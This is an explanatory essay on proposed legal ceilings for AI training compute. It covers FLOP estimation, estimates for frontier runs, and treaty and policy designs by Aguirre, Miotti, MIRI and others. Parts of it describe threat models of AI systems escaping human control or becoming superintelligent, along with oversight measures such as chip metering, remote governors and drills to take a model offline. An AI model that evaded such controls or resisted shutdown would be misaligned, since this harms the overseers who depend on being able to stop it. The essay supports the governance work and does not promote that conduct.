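# A high ceiling on AI training runs as a way to see into frontier development

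## What a training run is and how its size can be limited

A ceiling on AI training runs is a proposed legal limit on the amount of computation anyone may use to train an AI model. A high ceiling is set at or above the size of the largest current runs. Universities, startups and most companies would stay far below it, so it would bind only frontier developers, the few companies that train the largest and most capable models. Part of its appeal is that it might make those companies' work more visible, since someone would have to measure their training runs to check that they complied. Others want a much lower ceiling, a complete halt, disclosure duties without a ceiling, or a limit on something other than training computation.

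### From random numbers to a working model

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed recipe for combining them with a piece of text to guess what comes next. Training starts with random parameters, so the first guesses are random too. Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026) compares the parameters to knobs. The computer takes in part of a sentence, guesses the next token (a word or a fragment of one), and turns the knobs slightly to make the right answer more likely. It repeats this for trillions more words. Turning one knob once takes only a few additions and multiplications, but the largest models have trillions of knobs. This phase, called pretraining, produces a model that continues text fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks.

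Developers then tune the model. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many attempts at a task, a person or an automatic test scores them, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers use these later stages to improve the model's programming and mathematics in particular. The term "training run" covers every stage, from the first pass over the data to the last round of tuning.

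It is no longer clear how much compute the later stages add to the total. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, estimated that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of pretraining compute, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of. They advised regulators to count pretraining alone. That advice now looks dated. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, and expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once it had learned to scale up the stages after pretraining. A law that counted only pretraining would miss that growth, so enforcement depends partly on the rules for what counts as training compute.

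Running the finished model is called inference. The parameters no longer change, and a single answer takes very little compute compared with the training run. Summed over all users, however, inference can use several orders of magnitude more compute than training, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article. A ceiling on training runs does not limit inference.

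### Two ways to count

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Chip makers quote speed in FLOP per second, which is easy to confuse with FLOP. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares training compute to the distance a car travels and the chip's rating to the car's speed. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. 10^24 is a one followed by 24 zeros, and 10^25 is ten times as much.

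Sevilla, Heim and colleagues describe two methods of estimating the total. One starts from the model and its data:

*training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. To make a guess, the computer multiplies and adds once for each parameter, which takes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, which adds four. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP. If the developer goes through the same data more than once, the tokens are counted again on each pass.

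The other method starts from the machines:

*training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time*

Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that it delivers in practice. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for memory or for each other, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30–50% as typical for large runs. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026) lists a rated peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second for Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, so at 40% utilisation an H100 delivers about 400 trillion. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would then perform about 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second and take about 290 days to reach 10^27 FLOP. It would take about 234 days at 50% utilisation and about 390 days at 30%.

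Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months do not make economic sense, so a developer aiming for 10^27 FLOP would rather use more or faster chips than wait. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could repeat the training of GPT-4, which originally took 90 to 100 days, 23 times in a month. At that rate, it would pass 10^27 FLOP in roughly two months.

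The formulas draw on different evidence, so a regulator can check one against the other. Only the developer knows the number of parameters and tokens for certain, but both the developer and the data centre's owner know how many chips ran and for how long. If the two calculations differ by a factor of three, somebody has left something out. Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can, because the hardware method usually requires guessing the utilisation.

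Both methods are imprecise. Epoch AI counts an operation on low-precision numbers the same as one on high-precision numbers, although chips perform low-precision operations faster. Published totals also usually cover only the run that produced the final model, and the experiments before it can use a lot of compute. Epoch AI thinks it likely that GPT-5 took more compute than GPT-4.5 once those experiments are included, even though its final run was probably smaller.

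### Known runs, from 10^23 to 10^27

The first training runs above 10^23 FLOP produced AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing systems that DeepMind published in 2017. By Epoch AI's count, OpenAI's language model GPT-2 fell below that line and GPT-3, in 2020, was above it. The table continues from there.

| Model (developer) | Release | Estimated training compute, in FLOP | Who estimated or reported it, and when |
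|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 2022 | 2.6 × 10^24 | Internazionale, October 2026 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, mid-2025, low precision |
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, mid-2025, high precision |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, mid-2025, low precision |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI, mid-2025, speculative |
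| Grok-3 (xAI) | 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Epoch AI, mid-2025, high precision |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI, September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 2026 | nearly 10^27 | Internazionale, October 2026 |

Two of these illustrate the formulas. Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, so a total of 3.8 × 10^25 implies about 15.6 trillion training tokens. The estimate for Grok-3 in *Compute-intensive models*, a database table, is based on the training time of a cluster of 100,000 H100s. At the effective speed used above, the whole cluster would take about 134 days to reach Grok-3's total.

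The top of the table is the least settled part. In late September 2026, Epoch AI's summary still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, although GPT-6 Astra had come out at the start of that month. OpenAI has confirmed only that Astra was its largest run ever and used more than 100,000 chips in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The figure of nearly 10^27 is an outside estimate, as are most of the others, because the big developers do not publish the details of their training.

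Such estimates can be far off. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of a factor of three either way for its best-documented entries, and a factor of about 31 for its speculative ones. When a developer has published too little for either formula, Epoch AI may work backwards from the model's test scores, using models of known size as a guide. When Epoch AI checked this method on models whose compute it knew, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. These errors would matter greatly with a ceiling at 10^27, because if the estimate for Grok-3 were three times too low, its training run would already have exceeded it. Outside estimates can show roughly which developers are near a ceiling, but not which have kept to it.

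The compute used to train frontier language models has also grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, or tenfold roughly every 17 months. In February 2025, Grok-3 became the first model in Epoch AI's data trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI projected from the trend that about 30 models would exceed that level by the start of 2027. So unless the trend slows, a ceiling that only the leading company could reach when a legislature started drafting a law might affect a dozen companies by the time the law took effect.

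### Why not limit the number of parameters?

A cap on a model's parameter count is a weaker limit on what developers can build than a cap on training compute. Its advantage is that anyone who has the finished model can count the parameters, while the file doesn't show how much compute was used to train it.

One problem is that a model's "size" has become ambiguous. Many large models are now mixtures of experts. Their parameters are divided into blocks, and a small routing component picks a few blocks to process each token. Suppose such a model has 1 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active at a time. A limit of 500 billion parameters would prohibit the model if it applied to total parameters but allow it if it applied to active ones. Measuring compute avoids this ambiguity because only active parameters cause operations, so Epoch AI counts only the active experts. Training the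 model in this example on 15 trillion tokens takes 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A model that used all 1 trillion parameters for every token would take 20 times as much.

A developer can also keep the model small and train it for longer. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 150 trillion tokens takes the same 9 × 10^24 FLOP as training one with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, yet a parameter limit would treat the first model as a tenth the size of the second. This approach has drawbacks, because it departs from the best ratio of parameters to data for that amount of compute, and that much good text is hard to find. A developer could still use it to get around a parameter limit, and reinforcement learning makes doing so easier because it can make a model more capable without adding parameters.

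Large amounts of compute are harder to hide than a model's parameter count, so they are easier for outsiders to check. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, notes that OpenAI has not disclosed how many parameters GPT-6 Astra has. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) stresses that training at scale often needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power, and that only a few companies make those chips.

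Two weaknesses of a compute limit come up repeatedly in the debate. The first is that algorithmic efficiency improves, meaning developers need less training compute to reach a given capability. A fixed ceiling therefore allows more capable models each year, though people disagree about how much more capable. The second is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually larger, model. The new model gains some of the larger model's abilities with a fraction of the compute, and unless the rule includes it, the compute used to train the larger model does not count toward the new model's total.

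### Ceilings and reporting thresholds

An example of a ceiling is a rule that nobody may train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP. If the estimates in the table are right, every model in it would have been legal under this rule, though GPT-6 Astra would have been only just below the limit.

The European Union's AI Act sets a reporting threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which developers may exceed by any amount. The law presumes that a model above the threshold poses a systemic risk. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents (Heim and Koessler). By mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 publicly disclosed models above the threshold.

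A law can include both a reporting threshold and a ceiling, with runs in between allowed but reported. If a reporting threshold catches a harmless model, its developer does some unnecessary paperwork and testing, whereas a ceiling would prevent the model from being trained at all. For this reason Heim and Koessler want compute to serve as an initial filter that selects models for closer scrutiny. They call it a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk, and they argue that compute alone should not generally determine which safety measures a developer must take. Under a ceiling, compute alone determines whether a run is allowed, so anyone defending one has to explain why that is acceptable at the very top of the scale when it would not be lower down.

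### What there is to see

Sastry and colleagues define visibility as the ability to track and assess the development and use of advanced AI. They list mandatory reporting of training compute and an international register of AI chips as ways to get it, and put "compute caps" under a different heading, enforcement. To propose a ceiling for the sake of visibility is therefore to expect a tool of one sort to do a job of the other, and how well it could do so depends on what people want to see:

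- **That a run exists, and how big it is.** Developers, data-centre owners and chip records can all supply this. It can come early, because a developer has to plan the compute before the run begins.
- **What the model can do.** Someone has to test the model, so this comes later, and size is only a rough guide to the result. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic, and then performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP, an example given in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*.
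- **How the developer behaves.** This includes how well it guards the model, what it does when a test goes badly, and whether it admits to accidents. OpenAI told reporters, according to Axios, that other AI models had played a significant part in supervising Astra's training. No count of chips or FLOP would have revealed that.

The European duties cover all of these to some extent, through notification, evaluation and incident reports respectively. To enforce a ceiling, by contrast, a regulator strictly needs to know only that each run exists and how large it is. It could learn more about the models or the companies only through duties that the legislature attached to the ceiling, or through access that inspectors gained while enforcing it.

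## The case for a high ceiling

Most people who have proposed a ceiling on training runs want to prevent AI systems that humans could not control. They value visibility mainly as a means to that end, because a government can't forbid very large runs without finding out who is planning them. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, has proposed a high ceiling in some detail.

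### Why forbid the largest runs?

In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, Aguirre (2023) points out that developers use one generation of AI to help build the next. AI systems already write code, help design chips and train other models. Aguirre sees nothing that would slow this loop much, so he expects it to produce systems that outperform whole human institutions at nearly every intellectual task. He thinks no human organisation could control them.

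He argues that the only known way to build such a system today is to train a neural network with an enormous amount of compute. Companies could avoid the danger by not training such networks, but competitors and investors pressure them to continue, so governments have to set the limit.

Aguirre favors limiting compute over limiting what models can do because he thinks lawmakers would struggle to define a capability limit and to decide which models exceed it. Compute tracks capability fairly well, and auditors can count it once somebody has written good accounting rules. It also requires scarce hardware. A single company, ASML, makes the machines that etch advanced AI chips, and another, TSMC, makes nearly all of the chips. Aguirre concludes that checking compliance would require only a handful of large companies to cooperate, and that most buyers of ordinary computers would notice nothing.

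He also thinks the world would lose little. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, and people have barely begun to exploit existing general models. He admits that some cures would arrive later. But governments can raise a limit once somebody knows how to build larger systems safely, whereas a dangerous system already in wide use is very hard to withdraw.

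In 2023 Aguirre did not specify the size of the limit, but he treated GPT-4's level, about 10^25 FLOP, as a possible boundary between human-competitive and superhuman AI. In the 2025 version of his essay he set the ceiling at 10^27 FLOP, which no trained system had reached at the time. By the outside estimate, GPT-6 Astra has since come close to it, so a legislature that wants its ceiling to stay high will have to keep raising it. Each increase will permit runs that the old ceiling would have prevented.

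Aguirre calls a ceiling a blunt tool and concedes that, unless it is quite low, it probably won't prevent AI powerful enough to cause serious social disruption. He relies on it to stop runaway progress towards superintelligence, and on liability and licensing for systems below the ceiling.

### Aguirre's two limits and four stages

Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, which accompany the 2025 version, give the worked example. It would limit training to 10^27 FLOP and the rate at which a system computes its outputs (inference) to 10^20 FLOP per second. Aguirre estimated in 2023 that a model like GPT-4 needs 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second to match the speed of human thought, so the inference limit would allow at least 10,000 times that.

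The two numbers are consistent. About 100,000 H100 chips at their full rated speed perform 10^20 FLOP per second, so they would reach 10^27 FLOP in 116 days. Aguirre's reporting thresholds, 10^25 FLOP and 10^18 FLOP per second, are each a hundred times lower and correspond to about 1,000 H100s running for the same 116 days.

He would introduce the limits in four stages:

1. The US government, citing national security, asks companies to stop any new training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. This covers companies that are based in the US, do business there or use chips made there. The US urges other countries to follow, and makes clear that it may lift its pause if they don't.
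2. Within about a year, companies operating in the US must register every run they expect to exceed 10^25 FLOP in a government database. Chip makers must build controls into their hardware and software, so that a tightly connected cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP per second needs regular permission from a remote "governor" to go on computing. The custodian of the hardware, which is or includes the chip maker, reports to the database how much computation the chips have performed.
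3. The US, China and any other country that can make advanced chips negotiate an agreement and create an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Custodians now report to this agency as well as to their own governments. Members restrict exports of advanced hardware to countries that stay outside.
4. The chips report directly to the international agency. Its members agree on limits, which then become law in each country. The agency can lower them if algorithms improve, or raise them if developers can offer something like a proof of safety.

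The register and the metering come before any binding international ceiling. In the 2023 version, Aguirre pointed out that when the international talks began, the US would have requested a limit without imposing one, but would already be able to check compliance. If the talks failed, the US could lift its pause and keep the register.

The reports would begin as quarterly estimates made in good faith. Later, developers would have to attach a cryptographically certified total to each output of a model. Aguirre also wants estimates of each output's energy use and financial cost. He says the reporting is meant to provide a basis for the caps and for liability rules, whereas in the argument from visibility, the ceiling is a means to transparency.

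### Counting everything that went into a model

Aguirre's accounting rules would make the reports more revealing than a single total suggests. The reported compute would include data preparation, fine-tuning and, for a distilled model, the training of the larger model it learned from. Suppose a company uses 10^25 FLOP to train a small model on the outputs of two large models that took 6 × 10^26 FLOP each. The small model would count as 1.21 × 10^27 FLOP and exceed the limit, although each of the three runs would be legal on its own.

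To calculate this sum, the company has to know which models produced its training data and how much compute went into them. A regulator with these records could trace how one model descends from another, which nobody can do from the finished model alone. However, the rules don't count models that were trained and then discarded after looking at the results, so the total for a company's final model would leave out these experiments.

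A regulator would not learn from any of this what a model can do. Aguirre presents that as an advantage, because oversight could consist of measurements from the chips, "with no direct access to data or models themselves". Under his plan, regulators would learn more about the models through a separate set of rules, based on whether a system is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. A developer would have to register a system that is strong in two of these before training it. Before release, the developer would need a safety case (a documented argument that the risk is low enough), and independent auditors would test the system, including its internal workings. For a system strong in all three, the national authority would have to approve a safety and security plan before training started. These duties all apply below 10^27 FLOP, so a legislature could adopt them without the ceiling.

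### Earlier proposals

Aguirre's institute had already called for a limit in March 2023, in an open letter about "giant AI experiments". It asked AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that outsiders could verify, but it set no limit in FLOP. It also called for regulators to track large pools of computing power, so its proposals combined monitoring with restriction from the start.

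In a 2024 report commissioned by the US State Department, the consultancy Gladstone AI recommended that Congress outlaw AI training above a certain amount of compute and let a new federal agency set the limit. Gladstone's example was a limit just above the compute used to train GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, which was a high ceiling at the time.

### Inspectors present during the run

One proposed two-tier rule, which circulated on online AI safety forums, would reach much further into a developer's internal work. Inspectors would have to oversee any training run above a "Frontier" threshold as it happens, and runs above a higher "Horizon" threshold would be forbidden by default. The proposal gives no figure for either threshold.

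The inspectors would work for a government or an international body. They should know frontier AI well but have no past or present conflict of interest with the company they inspect, a combination that could be hard to find. They would test the model for dangerous capabilities at several points during training. If the model was becoming too dangerous for the precautions in place, they could pause the run, and the company could appeal.

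A fixed share of each run's compute would go to oversight, so the compute available to outside testers would grow with the models they test. If that share were 1%, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would give them 5 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of what it took to train GPT-4.

Both thresholds would rise slightly every day, on a published schedule, to avoid the sudden jump in capability that might follow the end of a pause. If somebody discovered a way to train models with much less compute, a neutral international board of experts could quickly vote to lower the thresholds. A company could exceed the Horizon threshold only if a supermajority of this board found its safety case convincing and every country in the agreement consented.

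Like Aguirre's, these rules count the compute behind any earlier model that a run builds on or takes training data from, back to September 2021. They also convert operations at different precisions into a standard unit, with an 8-bit multiplication counting as 1 and a 16-bit one as 1.2. With a Horizon threshold of 10^27, a run of 9 × 10^26 multiplications would be legal in 8-bit arithmetic, but in 16-bit arithmetic it would count as 1.08 × 10^27 and break the rule. A regulator would therefore need to know what precision a company trains its models at, as well as for how long.

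Of the ceiling designs described here, this one would let outsiders see the most, and earliest. They would learn about a dangerous capability as it emerged rather than after release. But this visibility comes from the Frontier threshold, above which runs are legal and supervised, so the inspectors would remain even if the legislature deleted the Horizon threshold.

### The Miotti and Wasil treaty

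Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, and the policy researcher Akash Wasil drafted a treaty with a similar structure and far lower thresholds. Under the text in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), countries would regulate AI systems above 10^21 FLOP and prohibit those above 10^24. GPT-2, from 2019, took about 10^21 FLOP to train, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), so regulation would begin with models that are tiny by today's standards.

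The treaty's ceiling of 10^24 is low. Miotti (2023), in *Taking control*, described it as "around the size of ChatGPT" and expected the vast majority of AI work to continue unhindered. Every model in the table of known runs used more compute than that. The treaty would ban developing, possessing or using systems above the ceiling, which today would include all the leading chatbots. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets the same limit.

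The treaty is still useful here because it spells out what enforcing a ceiling would require countries to reveal. Each country would report how many advanced chips it has in large concentrations, and where they are. Each country would also allow checks on those sites and searches for undeclared ones, and negotiate a procedure for independent evaluators to investigate within its borders. Developers would have to share evidence of dangerous capabilities, and the law would protect employees who reported violations. Developers of systems between the two thresholds would have to show that they were following safeguards such as risk assessments, predictions of dangerous capabilities and third-party audits.

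In *Taking control*, Miotti recommended that one major country begin alone, with a national ceiling and a government register of large training runs. He also wanted regular drills to test whether a government could stop a dangerous system. The government might, for example, arrange with OpenAI to take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. Such a drill would show outsiders whether the people in charge can actually turn a model off, which no report could show.

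### What the designers claim about visibility

These proposals largely omit the argument that a ceiling is worth having because it would reveal what frontier developers are doing. That argument is usually made for reporting thresholds, whose supporters often give government visibility as their main purpose.

Designers of restrictive agreements do tend to include monitoring, though. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, and five require reports on how companies use their compute. Aguirre's is the one without inspectors, which fits his preference for measurements taken by the chips. The proposed ceilings range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Aguirre's proposal and a 2025 proposal by Miotti and colleagues share the highest ceiling, which is a thousand times the limit in Miotti's 2023 treaty.

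A ceiling could make the frontier more visible in at least four ways. Some have more support from the designers than others, and a register without a ceiling would work just as well for some but not all of them.

### Developers would have to measure their runs

A company that may not exceed 10^27 FLOP in a training run has to keep a running total of the compute it uses and be able to prove that total. The ceiling's designers make this argument themselves. Miotti wrote that a government would need to monitor advanced AI development to implement a national ceiling. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain AI, proposes gathering all AI chip clusters above a certain size into monitored data centres to make a ban on large runs workable.

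A register could also require measurement, as Aguirre's does from 10^25 FLOP up, but a ceiling adds a stronger reason to check the numbers. If a company reports 8 × 10^26 FLOP for a run that took 1.6 × 10^27, it has filed a false report about a run that would be legal under a register alone but illegal under a ceiling of 10^27. A legislature is more likely to pay for inspectors and chip controls to catch illegal runs than to catch false reports about legal ones.

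This matters even more between countries. Until the US and China have both promised to limit their training runs, neither has much claim to know the size of the other's. *The Closing Window* includes international verification so that each country can be confident that its rivals are complying. It is reasonable to infer from this that mutual limits would reveal more than mutual reporting, since governments rarely accept foreign inspectors just to keep each other informed.

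A ceiling also gives companies more reason to hide large training runs. A developer planning a run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP might well report it to a regulator who would only record it, but not to one who would forbid it. So without good measurement, a ceiling could leave regulators with worse information than a register would.

Sources disagree about whether good measurement is possible. Aguirre believes that current chips already have the features needed for a first version. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists on-chip compute metering among the mechanisms that do not yet exist in a form fit for governance. Total computation alone would also be hard to interpret, because Aguirre's custodians would report everything their chips perform, including inference. If a company's chips perform 5 × 10^27 FLOP in a year and its registered runs add up to 8 × 10^26, the rest could come from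 customers using its chatbot or from an unregistered run. The regulator would need measurements that distinguish the two.

### Everybody would know the largest legal size

With a ceiling in force, the public would know without any report that no lawful training run had exceeded it. This benefit is an inference, since none of the designers mentions it. A register could provide the same information only by publishing its entries.

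Outsiders learn little from a ceiling alone. With a maximum of 10^27, they can't tell whether a particular model took 10^26 or 9 × 10^26, and the information is only as trustworthy as the enforcement. The ceiling could become more informative if several companies wanted larger runs than the law allowed, because they would then all train close to the limit. Outsiders would know roughly how much compute each leading model had taken, which today they have to guess. If one of those models then did much better than the others, training compute could not explain the difference, so the company must have found better methods or data, or be using more compute to run the model. Analysts could watch algorithmic progress much more directly than they can now.

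A published schedule like the one in the Frontier and Horizon rule would let regulators know years ahead how large a training run could lawfully be in any given month, unless the board of experts intervened. They could hire staff and prepare tests accordingly.

### Evaluators could study a frontier that had stopped growing

Testers who spend a year understanding one model may find that the next took five times as much compute to train. A ceiling would stop that growth. The designers come close to making this argument. Aguirre writes that his plan would provide valuable time, and that any decision to go further should rest on deep scientific understanding. Miotti wants research on controlling powerful systems to proceed without a race. Neither claims that a ceiling would let outside evaluators see more. That is an inference, and it depends on the ceiling because a register wouldn't slow developers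 down.

Aguirre expects a ceiling to make AI systems easier to understand. Developers could combine several smaller models and ordinary programs into one system whose parts communicate in human language, so that people could check which part did what and why. This takes more work than training one giant model, but he argues that a limit on compute would make it the more practical approach. That seems plausible for a low ceiling. But with a ceiling of 10^27, a company could still train a single model as large as any in existence, so it would have little reason to combine smaller ones instead.

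The bigger problem is that models can improve without growing. In 2023 Aguirre himself expected better algorithms, training methods and data to make systems of GPT-4's size considerably more capable, which was one of his reasons for thinking a ceiling would sacrifice so little. An evaluator would have to keep up with those improvements too, and they may be harder to notice from outside. Caputo (2025) argues that the era of ever larger pretraining runs was relatively transparent for regulators, because they could track the huge and growing amounts of chips and energy that scaling up takes, and because the size of a run roughly indicated what the model would be able to do. If a ceiling pushed companies to compete on methods instead, regulators could lose some of that transparency, because the important changes would take place in code and training data, which they can't observe by watching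 data centres.

### Companies might offer access in exchange for permission

A company that wants to exceed the ceiling needs permission, and a government can ask for something in return. It could demand tests of the current model, the results of internal experiments, or a permanent place for embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with the same ongoing access as an employee. A register doesn't give a government this bargaining power, because registered runs are already legal.

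All three designs allow changes to the limit or exceptions to it, but they require evidence of safety in return. Aguirre would raise the limit given something like provable guarantees. The treaty's agency could lift it on "compelling evidence" that the agency can safely build human-level AI and superintelligence. The Frontier and Horizon rule is the closest to a trade of access for permission, since an individual company could present its case to the board. It is an inference that companies would reveal their work to get permission, although it's hard to see how a company could convince a board of experts without showing them a great deal.

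Companies will offer access in exchange for permission to exceed the ceiling only if they think they can get that permission. Nobody can currently prove that a frontier model is safe, so companies would have no reason to offer access under Aguirre's standard. If the standard were easy to meet, companies would cooperate, but the ceiling would become a licensing system with inspections.

Miotti's version would move the largest runs out of the companies. In *Taking control*, he proposed allowing only a single international consortium to train above the ceiling, in closed facilities with an isolated network and security clearances. Miotti presents this as democratic oversight, and member governments would see far more than they do now, but the public might see less because the most advanced systems would be kept under the kind of security used for nuclear weapons research.

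A government could also require access by law instead of bargaining for it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) sets out four ways to slow American developers, none of which limits the size of a training run. It relies on outside auditors with extensive access inside the companies, and says that such auditors, backed by government enforcement, should be enough for domestic rules. A legislature willing to demand that access doesn't need a ceiling to bargain with. A ceiling would help most where a government can forbid a run but can't compel a company, or another country, to let inspectors in.

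## The case for a lower ceiling or a halt

A ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would let a company keep training models the size of GPT-6 Astra as its methods improve. Some researchers think that permits too much, because nobody knows how capable such models could become. One group wants a ceiling a thousand times lower. Others want to stop frontier training altogether, either by law or by changing what AI chips can do.

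### MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to prevent superintelligence until somebody can make it safely, has worked out a low ceiling in detail. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft treaty for a coalition led by the US and China. It defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and it treats training runs differently according to size:

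- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers need approval in advance, and the coalition's technical body monitors the run.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, nobody may train a model unless the technical body grants an exemption, for example for medical technology or self-driving cars.

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, would have been illegal under the lower ceiling. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a run at the ceiling would cost around a million dollars.

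People could keep using models trained before the agreement, however large, which Miotti's treaty would not allow. They could also tune these models further with up to 10^23 FLOP. MIRI counted 50 to 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025, and saw no feasible way to stop people using the many that anyone can download.

Before starting a training run in the middle band, the developer must show the technical body all of its training code and data. Inspectors from both the US and China must be physically present at the data centre and approve the run in writing. The developer may use only training methods from an approved list. During training, the technical body can ask for copies of the model and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

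MIRI's draft cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for setting a limit below what already exists. The treaty required the US and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

### Why so far below today's models?

MIRI's main argument is that nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a model that is dangerous in the way that worries it most. It does not think current models are dangerous in this way. Developers can use small experiments to predict how much better a larger model will be at guessing the next piece of text. But they cannot reliably tell from this how good the model will be at tasks such as AI research, and the predictions hold only while methods and data stay the same. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible thing is to brake hard.

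Training methods also improve. MIRI uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year, and suspects the recent pace is faster. It imagined the agreement taking effect after one or two years. At the estimated rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would by then achieve what takes 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP today.

Training would keep getting more efficient after that, so the draft also restricts research into better training methods. Otherwise, the coalition would have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips, until even consumer computers became a concern. A single invention can also bring years of progress at once. By one estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

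The other reason for a low ceiling is that models are already strong. MIRI notes that AI companies can no longer rule out that their models would substantially help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, and that OpenAI plans to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. MIRI wants to stop before anyone trains such a system, because a limit on training wouldn't restrict the use of one that already exists. Governments would then have to control inference too, which would be more invasive.

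This is a serious problem for a high ceiling. Aguirre's plan lets an international agency lower the limit if algorithms improve, but the agency might learn that the limit was too high only from a model that someone had already trained lawfully.

Uncertainty about the dangerous size doesn't justify 10^24 in particular, though, since 10^23 would be safer still. MIRI acknowledges that it is betting nobody could train a superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP and the methods available when the agreement starts. The best evidence for this is that much larger runs have not produced one. That evidence also gives some support to a ceiling of 10^26, but with a much smaller safety margin if methods improve.

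### Sixteen chips

To stop developers from training in secret, the draft would require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many.

Sixteen H100s, each running at an effective 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, together perform 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second. They would need about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, and about five years to reach the ceiling of 10^24. MIRI estimates 7.3 days and two years because it assumes 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs about twice as fast as 16-bit. Under the draft, an 8-bit operation counts in full, so a cheat could plausibly reach the ceiling in two years, which is still far longer than a normal training run.

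One reader objected online that the chip limit was too strict. The largest known run at the time had used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the reader calculated that 16 chips would need nearly 2,000 years to match it. Since runs of that size had not caused a catastrophe, the reader proposed allowing about 64 chips, which would take around 50 years to match the frontier even if methods became ten times more efficient.

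One of the proposal's authors replied that most of the disagreement came from the choice of ceiling, since the reader used 5 × 10^26 FLOP and MIRI used 10^24. That seems right. The reader's allowance for better methods also looks small, because methods that improve threefold each year would become ten times more efficient in about two years.

A low ceiling adds a lot to the work of monitoring. With a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, 16,000 H100s would take as long to reach the limit as 16 would under MIRI's ceiling, so a government could leave far larger groups of chips unmonitored and still have the same time to notice an illegal run.

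### A "hardwired" pause

In early October 2026, a group of 26 researchers proposed stopping frontier training for about ten years by changing which chips the world produces. Krueger (2026), a co-author of the plan, describes it in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which would only run approved models.

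The co-author Wesley Holliday explains in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that the new chips would restrict operations that training requires but inference doesn't. One version would build an approved model's parameters permanently into the circuits. Such a chip couldn't train anything, because training consists of changing the parameters.

Chips made for a single model already exist, but they are a poor investment while developers replace their models so often. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, three of the co-authors, say in their summary, *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, that a pause would make these chips more attractive. They think companies could keep earning money from existing models while training was paused.

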